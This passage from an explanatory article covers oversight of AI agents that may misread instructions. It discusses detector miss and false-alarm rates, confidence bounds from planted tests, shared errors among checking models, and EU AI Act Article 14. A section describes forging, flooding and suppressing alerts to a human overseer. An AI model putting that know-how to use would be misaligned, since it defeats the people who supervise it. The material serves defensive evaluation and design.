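| Harm before the safe state | Wrong accounts changed by then, with those beyond recovery counted separately | An agent that refuses every job does no harm |

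Recording the kind of harm helps with the last measure. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) uses fixed rules to separate safe successes from actions on the wrong target and actions that went too far. It also sorts the cases in which an agent took no action, so a useful question is counted separately from a refusal or an empty reply.

Sun and colleagues show why a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. They tested three models on three kinds of case, with 50 of each kind that a user should hear about and 50 that she didn't need to. The first kind had requirements missing from the task document, the second had altered behaviour in the program, and the third came from real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something.

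| Model | Missing requirements: caught / false alarms | Altered behaviour: caught / false alarms | Real sessions: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 64% / 28% | 84% / 52% | 90% / 88% |
| Kimi K3 | 76% / 22% | 86% / 38% | 50% / 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 70% / 24% | 72% / 24% | 46% / 36% |

GPT-5.6 Luna detected the most breakdowns in the real sessions, but it flagged nearly everything. Organising the evidence into a graph before the models read it improved detection in all nine comparisons and reduced false alarms in eight. Each figure is based on only 50 cases, so a score of 76% is compatible with a true rate from about 63% to 86%.

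The whole chain stops fewer misreadings than its detector flags. Suppose the detector flags 90% of planted misreadings, the manager answers 70% of the alerts in time, and 80% of her answers correct the agent. If the agent carries on when it gets no answer, the chain stops 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 50%, of the misreadings. If it leaves the accounts alone when she doesn't answer, those misreadings are stopped too, and the share rises to 0.9 × (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3), or about 77%.

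### What 300 catches in a row prove

Suppose the company plants 300 misunderstandings and the safeguards catch them all. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

In 300 cases, a miss rate above 1% would have produced at least one miss more than 95% of the time. The company saw none, so it can put the upper bound at about 1% with 95% confidence. When there are no misses, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives approximately this bound. One miss would raise the bound to about 1.6%, and three would raise it to about 2.6%.

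The calculation assumes 300 independent cases. If the tester wrote ten instructions and reworded each one 30 times, all 30 versions of an instruction may succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the company effectively has only ten results, and the bound is 26%.

The bound also applies only to misunderstandings like the planted ones, and testers can plant only those they think of. The company's record of past corrections is an obvious source of ideas, but it contains only the misunderstandings that somebody noticed. A new model, or a new department using the agent, is a reason to test again.

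Measuring the false alarm rate takes a larger test, because most instructions are read correctly. If the detector raises no alarms on 300 unaltered jobs, its false alarm rate could still be 1%. At that rate, 10,000 actions that include 100 misreadings would produce 99 false alarms.

### When the detector makes the same mistake

A detector built on a model similar to the agent's is likely to misread the same instructions, so its miss rate has to be measured on the instructions the agent misreads. If both take "inactive" to mean 90 days, the detector will find nothing wrong with the list of 9,000. Suppose the agent misreads one instruction in 100 and the detector misses one error in ten overall. Multiplying the two rates suggests that one misreading gets through per 1,000 instructions, but if the detector shares the agent's misreading six times out of ten, at least six get through.

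Researchers have mostly measured shared errors with multiple-choice questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had made them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly.

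*ClinEdge* (2026) similarly found that most of the seven medical AI systems it tested chose the same wrong option on nine of its 11 multiple-choice cases, although the benchmark collects cases that are hard for such systems.

Shared errors also reduce what a panel of models is worth. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones), their votes carry as much evidence as this many independent judges:

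n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Adding more judges with errors this correlated can never raise the equivalent number of independent judges above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten other judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and reports that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

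It is clearer that the systems' failures overlap than how much they do. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared systems from six labs on 41 questions. Among the questions that at least one system got wrong, the share that most systems got wrong was 47% under one scoring method and 14% under another.

The overlap also varies between pairs of models. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how similarly 38 models write by compressing their answers together, since texts with shared patterns compress better. The least similar pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar. A company could use this measure to choose a second model, though Tieman and Markou did not test whether doing so makes a combined system more reliable.

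Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, describes a case closer to a misread instruction than multiple-choice errors are. His software compared two public catalogues of objects in orbit and used two different programs to count each kind of disagreement. Both programs found 932 objects that one catalogue listed as still in orbit and the other listed as no longer in orbit. The correct figure was about 220. Both programs relied on the same incorrect list of what the status codes meant.

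Rovai then asked three Claude models, 75 times in all, to write an independent check. In 72 cases the new program also returned 932. Thirty of the requests included the catalogue's definitions of the codes, and 29 of the resulting programs still repeated the error. The test covered one dataset and one family of models, but it suggests that asking a model for an independent check achieves little.

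### Models, rules and people as checks

Checking a program in a fresh conversation with the same model can help catch faults. In Sion and April's study, the agent that wrote the programs caught 85% of 46 planted faults with its own tests. The same model caught 95% in a fresh conversation, and a model from another provider caught 85%. But even after the researchers corrected their software, the check in a fresh conversation would have blocked a correct program in eight of 15 runs.

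In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), two reviews by the same model found 43% of 150 planted errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 57%. Two reviews by the other company's model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from using a stronger reviewer. Song also reports that some of the records are of uncertain origin.

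In both studies, reviewers looked for faults planted in finished work, not for a misread request. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that however many models review the work, they judge it against a specification they did not write and cannot question. Three more models given the manager's sentence would know no more than the first about what the manager meant by "inactive".

| Check | Why it may catch the misreading | When it fails too |
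|---|---|---|
| Same model, fresh conversation | It hasn't seen the agent's notes | It reads "inactive" the same way |
| Different model | Its training may favour another reading | It has the same sentence and the same files |
| Fixed rule, such as a limit of 500 deletions | It interprets nothing | The wrong list has 430 accounts, or the agent wrote the rule |
| The manager | She knows what she meant | She approves without reading |

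The checks are most useful when they draw on different information. A second model that reads the retention policy and the log of earlier clear-outs might notice what the agent missed. A fixed limit uses almost no resources and works at any hour. Only the manager can settle what she meant, so the other checks should be used to decide when to ask her.

A check from outside the agent helps even if it gives no reason. Models that Cuadron and Gupta asked to judge finished code were right 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Agents completed 59% of the chains of requests, up from 51%, when a message told them after each failed request that verification had failed and they were allowed one repair attempt. However, they also broke something that had been working in more chains than they did without the message.

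### Interference with the alerts

Someone may also attack the alerts on purpose. Testers can imitate the three basic attacks: forging alerts, sending floods of them, and suppressing them.

A forged alert could persuade the manager to approve a deletion. Authentication is the main defence. The sender attaches a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the receiving software rejects any message whose code doesn't match. Adding a time and a serial number stops someone from resending an old, genuine approval. But authentication shows only that the sender had the key and that nobody altered the message. An agent that has read a false document will send a false alert with a valid code, and anyone who steals the key can forge messages that the software accepts.

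An attacker can flood people with alerts to cause alarm fatigue or to send more than they can answer. People can also fall behind without an attacker, as Waymo's remote workers did in San Francisco. Limiting how many alerts each source can send protects the manager's attention, but it doesn't separate important alerts from trivial ones. If the limit is ten an hour, an attacker can trigger ten trivial alerts to block the eleventh. The software should therefore group similar alerts instead of discarding them, and reserve a separate allowance for alerts about actions nobody can undo.

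Serial numbers reveal a gap once a later message gets through, and a missing heartbeat reveals complete silence, but neither measure can make a blocked message arrive. The fallback then keeps the accounts safe, though anyone who can block messages can also stop the work. That is tolerable for a clean-up of old accounts, but a hospital or an ambulance service would need a second channel and staff who can carry on without the system.

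### Drills without the agent

In a manual-operation drill, staff do the agent's work with the agent switched off. Before the first drill, the company should decide who may order the switch to manual work, what would justify it and which tools the staff will still have. During the drill, the company should measure how long staff take to get the work running steadily and how many mistakes they make compared with a normal day. It should also record who has taken part, because people who joined after the agent arrived may never have done the work without it.

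Talking through the procedure around a table will reveal missing passwords and phone numbers but not lost skills. The two-year rule may turn out to exist only in the agent's instructions. A short drill can also make a backlog look manageable. If the agent handles 600 customer requests a day and the staff can handle 400, the staff will be only about 100 behind after one morning but 600 behind after three days, a full day's work for the agent.

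The first drills should take place at a quiet time, with the agent ready to return. Later ones should come without warning, since people who know the date will look up the procedure the day before. When the agent returns, it can start by only making suggestions, which the company compares with what the staff decided. Because the staff worked from the written policy, not the agent's notes, a difference may expose a misreading that every automatic check missed.

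### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including some used for recruitment, credit checks and border control. An agent that rejects job applicants would probably be in this class, but one that deletes old customer accounts probably would not.

Article 14, whose text appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

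- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

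These duties were due to apply from August 2026 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from August 2027 to those built into regulated products. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* lists human oversight among the obligations the Commission proposed to postpone. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) confirms the new date of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems. The date for AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and vehicles is 2 August 2028, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

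Article 14 doesn't define the safe state or specify how quickly a system must reach it. The stop button depends on a person noticing that something is wrong, and the article doesn't require a system to detect its own misreading, ask a question or fall back when nobody answers. Article 15, on robustness, mentions fail-safe plans only as one option.

The Act also sets no figures for missed errors, false alarms or response times. Article 9 requires providers to test against measures and thresholds they have chosen beforehand. Companies that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the Act doesn't require them to practise working without the AI. Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. COBALT says they are still in development and gives that as a reason for the delay.
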